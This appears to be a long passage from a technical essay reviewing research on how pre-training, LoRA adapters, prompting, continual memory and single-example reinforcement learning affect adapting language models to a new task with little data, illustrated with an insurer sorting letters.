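Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pre-training, so their formula gives no sign of whether more of it would keep helping. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took up this question a year after his argument with Drexler's report. He borrowed a formula from Mikami and colleagues, who had studied transfer from synthetic images to real ones:

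$$L = (A \, p^{-\alpha} + G) \, f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the new data, $p$ the number of pre-training steps and $f$ the amount of task data. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit, and the exponents differ from those in the earlier law. As $p$ grows, $A p^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero and leaves $G$, the *transfer gap*. The product $G f^{-\beta}$ is the part of the loss that only task data can reduce.

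Barnett used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. He fine-tuned 15 saved copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on ten amounts of data from each of five sources, for a total of 750 runs. The last column below gives the gap term for $f$ = 1,000.

| Task data | $G$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | $G f^{-\beta}$ at $f$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
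| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| A statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.10 |

The gap term for the biographies is ten times that for the mathematics papers, which changes what a developer should pay for. If $f$ is 500 and the developer starts from the final Pythia model, after 143,000 steps, the fitted values imply that unlimited further pre-training would lower the loss on the biographies by about 0.02, while doubling the task data would lower it by 0.10. On the mathematics papers, unlimited further pre-training would lower the loss by about 0.03, and doubling the task data would lower it by less than 0.01. For an insurer whose letters are full of private categories like K7,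 the biographies are probably the closer comparison.

Barnett expected a large gap for the genome data, since a cat's DNA has nothing in common with English, but found a small one. He attributes this to the sequence having little structure that a model could learn, as its high $E$ suggests. A file of random digits would be an extreme case, because once a model had learned that the digits were random, neither pre-training nor task data could help. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that the model performs well on the data or that the data resembles its pre-training. The genome runs were also the most erratic of the five.

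The emails' gap is harder to explain. It is larger than the mathematics papers' gap, even though the emails were in Pythia's pre-training data and the papers appeared afterwards. If $G$ measured only how far the new data lies from the old, the papers should have the larger gap.

Some of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so the true gap could be zero. Separating $G$ from $E$ is also difficult with so little task data. The largest set had $f$ = 1,100, which the paper describes as tokens in one place and data points in another. If these are tokens, the set is less than two pages of text. Over this range, $f^{-\beta}$ for the biographies falls only to about 0.42, and a term that shrinks this slowly is easy to mistake for a constant.

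The bigger limitation is that Barnett tested only one model size. He suggests that gaps may shrink as models grow, but he had too little computation to check. Shrinking gaps would fit the value of $\beta$ that Hernandez and colleagues found, and would mean that gaps measured on a model this small overstate the problem for current ones. His whole experiment used less than a millionth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, so repeating it at several sizes would be cheap by industry standards.

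### What the formulas imply when task data is plentiful

The two laws disagree about what happens as a developer collects more task data. In the law of Hernandez and colleagues, the multiplier falls, so pre-training gradually stops mattering. In the one Barnett used, it doesn't fall. Suppose a model with $p$ steps of pre-training and $f_1$ of task data reaches the same loss as one with only $q$ steps and $f_2$. Then

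$$\frac{f_2}{f_1} = \left( \frac{A q^{-\alpha} + G}{A p^{-\alpha} + G} \right)^{1/\beta},$$

and the right-hand side contains no $f$. Extra pre-training multiplies the task data by the same factor whether there is a little of it or a lot. With the fitted values, the second half of Pythia's pre-training was worth about 10% more task data on the biographies and about eight times more on the mathematics papers.

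Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a third form to image models, in which separate terms for pre-training data $D_p$, model size $M$ and fine-tuning data $D_f$ are added together:

$$\text{error} = c_0 + c_1 D_p^{-\alpha} + c_2 M^{-\beta} + c_3 D_f^{-\gamma}$$

The constant $c_0$ is the error that would always remain, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set the scale of the other terms. Under this formula, no amount of fine-tuning data can make up for weak pre-training, because $c_1 D_p^{-\alpha}$ does not change as $D_f$ grows. Under Barnett's formula, enough fine-tuning data can make up for it, because $f^{-\beta}$ also multiplies the pre-training term and shrinks it toward zero.

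The addition can't be right in general, because a model trained from scratch on enough images of the right kind does very well. But it may describe the range that Yang and colleagues studied, with models of 2.5 to 38 million parameters and between a thousand and a million images. In that range, pre-training data had the largest effect on error, followed by model size, and fine-tuning data had only a modest effect. The pre-training and task data were both images, so transfer was easier than between English and Python.

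A curve can fit the measured range very well and still have the wrong shape outside it. For example, Barnett's formula gives a loss above 120 for the biographies with no pre-training and $f$ = 1,000, though a model guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11. All three laws seem useful for deciding whether to buy somewhat more data of one kind or another, but they can't predict how a much larger model will do on a task unlike those tested.

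Developers can also change the pre-training data, which a law for one fixed mixture does not account for. *ATLAS* (2025) fits laws for multilingual models that account separately for transfer for individual languages, and reports that this improves the fit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports, besides the finding in its title, that the best share of documents to discard changes predictably with scale and that larger models do better with less severe filtering. A developer who knows the target can therefore reduce a transfer gap by choosing data close to it, though doing this separately for every client would give up much of the saving from a shared model.

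### When more pre-training makes adaptation harder

Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training can also hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, their smallest models, which had about a million parameters, did worse if they had been pre-trained than if they were trained from scratch. They still trailed with 10 or even 100 times the amount of data that should have been enough. The researchers call this *ossification*, meaning that pre-training leaves the parameters in a position that later training has trouble changing. They did little tuning for this case and thought that large models might behave differently. Because ossification appears only when task data is abundant, it hardly matters to a firm with 200 letters.

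Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, roughly level with a copy trained on half as many tokens. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the loss was only 2 or 3%.

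Models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not show this effect, but they may not have been trained for long enough relative to their size. The small model began to degrade at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones had reached only about 430. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is at almost 1,900. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when degradation begins, but if it does, widely used models are not far from the level at which the small model began to degrade.

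To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The same noise did more damage the longer a model had been pre-trained. The loss after adding noise fell at first, while the gains from pre-training outweighed this growing fragility, and then rose. Fine-tuning with large enough steps showed the same pattern. Smaller steps did less damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

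Their theory, which covers a much simplified linear network, explains why a turning point should exist. The network learns features one at a time in order of strength. Learning the $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the loss but also adds a new place for noise to do damage. The net change in loss after noise is at least

$$(2 d \gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\, \sigma_n,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Strong early features make this negative. Once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, each further feature makes the disturbed network worse.

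Ossification and overtraining are nearly opposite problems. The ossified models could not learn enough from the new data, while the overtrained models changed too easily and lost what they had already learned.

Several groups have since argued that the number of tokens is not the main cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the main cause is the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers normally reduce toward the end of pre-training. They measured *sharpness*, or how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. The developers of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, held the learning rate steady for most of the run and cut it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the steady period and rose steeply with the cut, and forgetting after fine-tuning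 jumped at the same point.

That is good evidence against the number of tokens alone as the explanation, though Rofin and colleagues accept that it is correlational. It does not fully overturn the earlier result, because every run in the small experiments by Springer and colleagues ended with a learning rate of zero, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile. A longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

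The practical advice is much the same under either explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, whose team overlaps with Springer's, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \, \kappa.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the original loss in that direction. Someone who fine-tunes a model can keep $\Delta$ small. Rofin and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning rate caused less forgetting at the same training loss. The developer of the base model can reduce $\kappa$ by pre-training in a way that favours flat regions, where small parameter changes barely raise the loss.

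Watts and colleagues used a method that searches for such regions. In a 60-million-parameter model later fine-tuned on code, it cut forgetting by 80%. Because the method roughly doubles the computation of each training step, they applied it to a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, only for a final 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. This reduced forgetting after mathematical fine-tuning by 31%.

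Simpler changes also help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, never lowered the learning rate during pre-training. Their models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning than models trained with a decaying rate, even when they had performed worse before fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, report a similar reversal with stronger *weight decay*, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero during training.

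Overtraining therefore looks more like a fault in common training recipes than a limit on how far one model can be adapted. But it makes scores before adaptation a less reliable way to judge a foundation model. In the earlier cost comparison, how a developer spends $F$ on the shared model also affects $a$, the cost of each adaptation, and the model with the best scores may not have the lowest $a$.

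### Learning more from the same text

A developer could also try to learn more from scarce data without pre-training on other material. If that became practical, separate systems would have less need to start from a shared model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far this approach can go. Their own concern was that the computation spent on pre-training grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, but used as much computation as they could.

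The obvious approach is to train a larger model and show it the same text many times. This soon fails, because the model begins to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the usual setting, prevented this. With each setting tuned, loss fell steadily with the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

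An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. An *ensemble* of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models, whose predictions were averaged, beat the estimate for the infinitely large model. A plausible reason is that each model picks up different regularities in the text.

They express the gains as data efficiency, the factor by which the standard recipe's data would have to grow to match the result.

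| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Data efficiency, largest version trained | Data efficiency, extrapolated to infinite size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 (1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29 |
| Ensemble | 3.75 (five models of 1.4 billion) | 5.17 |

The 5.17 figure comes from fitting one curve to the limits of other curves, so 3.75 is more reliable. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar extrapolated gains. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist with more data, but 1.6 billion tokens is only about a two-thousandth of the number used to train OLMo-1B.

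These gains in data efficiency take much more computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens times passes over the data. The single 1.4-billion-parameter model made 8 passes. Using an ensemble of five such models raised data efficiency from 2.09 to 3.75. If each of the five made 16 passes, following the paper's rule of thumb, the ensemble took ten times as much computation as the single model and about 370 times as much as one pass by a 300-million-parameter model.

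An ensemble can be replaced by a single model that takes much less compute to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original training text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. When a single model generated the text instead, a new model of the same size trained on the mixture still outperformed it.

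So data efficiency in training from scratch is improving, by a factor of two to four in actual runs at this scale, for developers who can use hundreds of times more computation per token. This is far below the multiplier of 475 that pre-training gave with 300,000 characters of Python, but the comparison depends on the amount of data. Two hundred million tokens is around 800 million characters. For that much Python and a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the law of Hernandez and colleagues gives total effective data of a little under four times the real amount. This calculation extrapolates their fit and compares Python with web text, so the close match with the from-scratch figure of 3.75 is partly luck. It still suggests that heavy computation can substitute for pre-training when a developer has hundreds of millions of tokens, while a developer with only 200 letters cannot make that substitution.

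The same methods also reduce the data needed to adapt an existing model. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens and standard settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31%. Better settings and repeated passes over the same text raised it to 36%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 41%. Standard training on the full 73 billion tokens reached 39%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the full-data run did not use the improved settings, which would presumably have raised its score too. If computation can replace data both in training from scratch and in adapting an existing model, it lowers $s$ and $a$ together, so cheaper computation alone won't settle the choice between separate systems and a shared one.

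## Experiments on learning a new task from little data

Hernandez and colleagues calculated effective data transferred by measuring how well a model predicts text. An insurer with 200 letters is more concerned with whether a model can learn to sort them. Researchers have tested this kind of learning with prompts, *adapters* (small sets of parameters added to a model), and reinforcement learning.

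### The same facts in a prompt or in the parameters

GPT-3 could already learn some tasks from its prompt in 2020, because attention layers let a model's prediction for a new letter depend on every labelled letter earlier in the prompt.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model can infer from facts in its prompt with what it can infer after fine-tuning on the same facts. One experiment used short descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in the training data. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got almost none right, although guessing would have scored 25%. It always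 preferred names that had come at the end of a sentence during training. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, the model got nearly all right.

This failure could affect the insurer. If its staff manual defines K7 as the category for inherited policies, a model fine-tuned on the manual might explain K7 correctly but still not assign it to a letter about an inherited policy, because that requires going from the description to the name. Fine-tuning on labelled letters avoids the problem, since each example gives the letter first and then its category.

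Prompting had a smaller advantage in another experiment. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of 110 invented categories from real facts about animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that a model could not answer from its pre-training. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in this experiment. The researchers suggest that related facts helped, as "eagles have wings" might help a model conclude that eagles are birds. When the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category, prompting was barely better than fine-tuning.

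They also combined prompting with fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then fine-tuned on the original data together with this text. The result often matched or beat prompting. All the facts in the added text followed from the original data, so ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use information that was already there. An insurer could do the same with its manual, though this would take some extra computation.

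All the main experiments used one model, which is now old, and the nonsense words may understate how well prompting works. For the largest datasets, the researchers had to put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because performance fell as the prompt grew. So the results are good evidence that the two methods generalise differently, but they don't establish that prompting is always better.

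### Learning from a document nobody has seen before

A new service usually needs more than simple facts like those about celebrities. The tasks in *CL-bench* require a model to learn from a long document, such as the laws of a fictional country, the manual for an unfamiliar product or a set of experimental measurements. Experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. They wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them.

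The best of ten leading models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks, and the average was 17.2%. In most failures, the model ignored something in the document or applied it wrongly. In one task, a user who wants to send hazardous material by drone demands that the model call a function that bypasses the safety checks. The documentation lists no such function, and Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

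These scores understate how well the models learn. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would meet all 16.6 only about a quarter of the time, since $0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$. Real errors cluster, so this is only an illustration, but a model can have a low solve rate and still have learned most of a document. Between a third and a half of failures also involved the wrong format, which has more to do with following instructions than with learning. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do considerably better.

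Models did fairly well when they had to find and apply explicit provisions. On legal and regulatory rules, every model solved more than 29% of tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. They did much worse when they had to discover a pattern in data or reason within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of tasks on average. An insurer should therefore expect more from a model given a written sorting policy than from one that must infer it from past decisions.

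More elaborate ways of supplying the document may not help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. It also reports that 95.5% of the specification items examined could be traced to the task or document, most of them to explicit statements. The models were therefore mostly failing to use information they had.

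### Keeping what the prompt taught

A prompt does not change the model's parameters, so staff who explain K7 to the model on Monday have to explain it again in a new session on Tuesday. Researchers in *continual learning* look for ways to carry experience from one task to the next.

The simplest way for a system to learn from earlier problems is to keep the whole history in the prompt. The model can also keep its own notes, or the system can store past experience in a database and retrieve relevant items. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems on sequences of related problems from six fields. (It is unrelated to *CL-bench*.) In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries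 per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model might do well on such problems without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated the gain as

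$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experienced}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. Suppose an agent that starts afresh uses 12 of its 15 queries, for a score of 0.2, and an experienced one uses 6, for a score of 0.6. If the maximum is 1, the gain is $0.4/0.8$, or 50%.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
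|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Model keeps its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
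| Model keeps its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the prompt works better than dedicated memory systems. It does work better than notes and playbooks, but with GPT-5.4 its gain is indistinguishable from Mem0's. It seems safer to conclude that memory systems add little as long as the history fits in the prompt. The benchmark's sequences contain only tens of problems, while a real deployment may run for months.

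The systems learned most on tasks that mainly required memory. In a task about radio channels, for example, transmitters go silent for long stretches, but an agent that remembers earlier scans can still report their channels as occupied. In disease studies, where the useful pattern was hidden among misleading correlations, no system learned much. The agents also tended to stick with early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. With GPT-5.4 and a full history, almost all the gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task, and little of it carried over to a new version.

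*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents that do machine-learning research. Each task in its sequence is a full research cycle, in which the agent forms a hypothesis, edits and runs code, and chooses a solution within a fixed budget. The paper measures how experience from earlier cycles changes where an agent starts, what it explores and how well it performs.

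Experience can also be stored in the parameters, where it takes up no room in the prompt. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that does this. Lampinen and colleagues provide a small example, in which fine-tuning on the written-out inferences a model made from its prompt moves those inferences into the parameters. Repeating this risks the forgetting that Springer and colleagues measured, which is one reason to leave the original parameters unchanged.

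### A small addition to a large model

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, does this by adding a separate correction to the model's large tables of parameters, called weight matrices. If $W$ is a matrix with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Training leaves $W$ fixed and changes only $B$, a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix, and $A$, an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix. The developer chooses a small *rank* $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

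The saving comes from the shapes of the matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain

$$r(d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}}) = 16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072,$$

or 0.8% as many. In exchange, the correction can be only a sum of 16 simple patterns, each of them one column multiplied by one row.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, tested when this restriction does harm. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data with ranks from 1 to 512, and tuned the learning rate for each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same final loss. When the rank was too low for the amount of data, learning slowed partway through, as if the adapter had run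 out of capacity.

Some earlier disappointments with LoRA may have come from how people used it. The original recommendation was to add corrections only to the attention layers. Thinking Machines found that this performed clearly worse than adapting the other main layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, even when the number of new parameters was about the same. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so a fair comparison has to tune the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA remained weak when training on many examples at once, whatever the rank. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small independent replication on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, also found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when data is scarce and needs a learning rate ten times higher.

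Earlier work cited by Thinking Machines found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit per token for a pre-trained model to learn. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, so by this rough calculation it has room for what a model would learn from about 6 million tokens. The insurer's 200 letters come to roughly 75,000 tokens, so capacity is no obstacle, but the adapter may still not learn a good rule from them. The experiments used thousands of examples or more, so they don't show whether 200 are enough.

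LoRA also reduces the computation needed for training. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications for each token, and LoRA takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$. With $N$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. The memory saving is often more important, because full fine-tuning typically needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

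One server can also keep a single copy of the base model in memory with many adapters, and answer requests for all of them together. The insurer's letter sorter, a bank's fraud detector and a hospital's note summariser could run this way. Each would be a separate service in Drexler's sense but would share nearly all its parameters with the others, as Barnett expected.

### One problem and two million attempts

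In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had predicted this because a model that receives only a score at the end of each attempt gets about one bit of information per attempt. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gave it at most 320,000 bits, few enough for even the smallest adapter to store.

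If the scores carry so little information, a model might not need many different problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the number to one. At every step, the model makes 1,024 attempts at the same problem, in groups of eight, and an attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

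$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

It makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to reinforce.

One problem asks for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The solution requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The untrained model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. Training a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on a different problem alone, one in geometry, raised its score on MATH500, a standard test, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests, with the geometry problem in the first row and the sail problem in the others.

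| Model | Before training | After training on one problem | After training on 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Within 100 steps, the model answered the training problem correctly nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. By step 1,860, its answers to the training problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems remained normal. By then it had attempted the training problem about 1.9 million times, so training on one example takes a lot of computation even though it needs almost no data.

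Wang and colleagues also used the test scores to choose which saved copy of each model to report, which inflates the results somewhat. They ranked the problems by first training on all 1,209, so their method of finding a good one required the full set, although nearly every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by around 30 points. The larger concern is that the Llama model gained little from either one problem or all 1,209. A single example seems to produce as much improvement as the full set would, and the size of that improvement depends mostly on the model.

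*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem designed to combine several fields worked better than any natural one.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

A model can't learn enough mathematics from a single question about a sail to double its score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason and that training brought out this ability. They also ran experiments in which they changed the rewarded answer or removed the reward.

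| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| Reward for a long number that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a push toward more varied output | 63.4% |

Pushing the model toward more varied output thus produced about 70% of the full gain without any information about which answers were right. Some of this improvement probably came from better formatting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting how the model presents its answers accounts for a large part of the gain, whether training uses one problem or many, though the sail problem added something beyond that. Rewarding the right answer still helped, giving about ten points more than a reward the model could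 never earn.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea further by giving rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 percentage points on MATH500, compared with about 29 from correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is surprising because they are unrelated to the quality of an attempt, so their effects should cancel out on average.

The updates from random rewards may fail to cancel out because the training algorithm has a safeguard against sudden changes. Once an answer has become much more or much less likely than before, the algorithm ignores further movement. This *clipping* cuts off some updates and leaves others, so random rewards can still push the model in a consistent direction. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is, which fits Wang and colleagues' result with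 no reward.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes many of these results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims that the training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and traces this change to particular layers. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by contrast, treats its training problems as uncontaminated because their datasets are not among Qwen's listed sources. That is also weak evidence, given how many reworded duplicates Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data.

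Qwen's developers pre-trained their models on data meant to improve mathematics, so Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main reinforcement-learning experiments. Most of the large gains from training on a single problem or with random rewards come from those Qwen models, so those gains are a poor guide to how much such training would help on a task that a developer had not prepared for.

A better experiment would start with a model whose pre-training data is public and test it on problems that a program generates afterwards. Researchers would train copies of it with correct rewards and with several kinds of false ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* defines three that would serve: a coin flip, the reverse of the correct score, and a reward for the model's own most common wrong answer. They would also let the original model attempt each test problem thousands of times. Suppose it has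 a 1% chance of solving some problem. It will nearly always fail at the first attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%.$$

If training makes the model solve this problem every time, it has made an existing ability reliable.

| Comparison | Training brings out a skill | Training triggers memorised answers | Training teaches a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
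| Newly generated problems | Scores rise | Scores stay flat | Scores rise |
| False rewards instead of correct ones | Much of the gain may remain | Much of the gain may remain, but only on old problems | The gain disappears |
| Many attempts by the original model | It sometimes solves the same problems | It sometimes solves the old problems | It never solves some of them |

Even this experiment might not give a clear answer. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the original model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 200 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 99%, the model will succeed 61% of the time. It can now do a job that it could hardly ever do before, although training has taught it no new step. Calling this elicitation doesn't make it less useful to someone who needs the job done.

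The distinction matters more for predicting what else the model can learn. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs an occasional success to build on. One of the problems that Wang and colleagues tried was so hard that the model almost never solved it, and training on it raised the MATH500 score by only 9 points. If pre-training has left a model with no chance of succeeding at a task, a handful of examples and a scoring program won't change that. Reinforcement learning can still teach new things in other settings. The rules of chess already imply which moves are good, so a program that plays enough games can discover strategies that nobody gave it. But that takes long training on varied positions, and a firm with one example is in a very different situation.

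### How much pre-training has to cover

TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is a useful case because its developers decided exactly what its pre-training would contain. Suppose the insurer has records of 300 past claims, with columns for the amount, the age of the car and whether the claim was fraudulent, and wants to predict fraud in new ones. It would usually train a small model on those 300 rows. TabPFN instead takes the rows and a new claim as input and returns a prediction in a single pass, without further training.

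Its developers wrote a program that invents tables. For each one, the program draws a random set of rules by which some columns depend on others, generates rows from these rules and adds noise. They then hid some of the values and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest of the table, over many millions of tables. In effect, the transformer learned to approximate

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi,$$

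where $D$ is the table, $x$ the new row, $y$ the value to predict and $\varphi$ a set of rules that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all possible rules, with more weight on those that fit the data. Calculating it exactly would be hopeless, but the transformer learns a shortcut from practice.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described the second version of TabPFN in *Nature* in 2025. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest existing methods that had been tuned for four hours. That time excludes pre-training, which the developers did once. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, raised the limits to about 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Much larger tables contain enough data to train a separate model well, so pre-training helps less.

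TabPFN works on insurance claims even though it was pre-trained entirely on synthetic tables. Pre-training only had to cover the kinds of relationships that columns in real tables tend to have. If fraud depended on the claims data in a way that never occurs in tables from the program that generated the training data, 300 rows would probably be too few.

The other successes with very little data fit this pattern. The Qwen model could already solve the sail problem, and a model that reverses an invented fact in its prompt was trained on many real facts stated in both directions. *CL-bench* is the best counter-example among these experiments. GPT-5.1 solved nearly a quarter of its tasks with the documents, and the solve rate without them was less than 1%. The documents must therefore have supplied knowledge that pre-training had not, which shows that prompts can do more than draw out what a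 model already contains.

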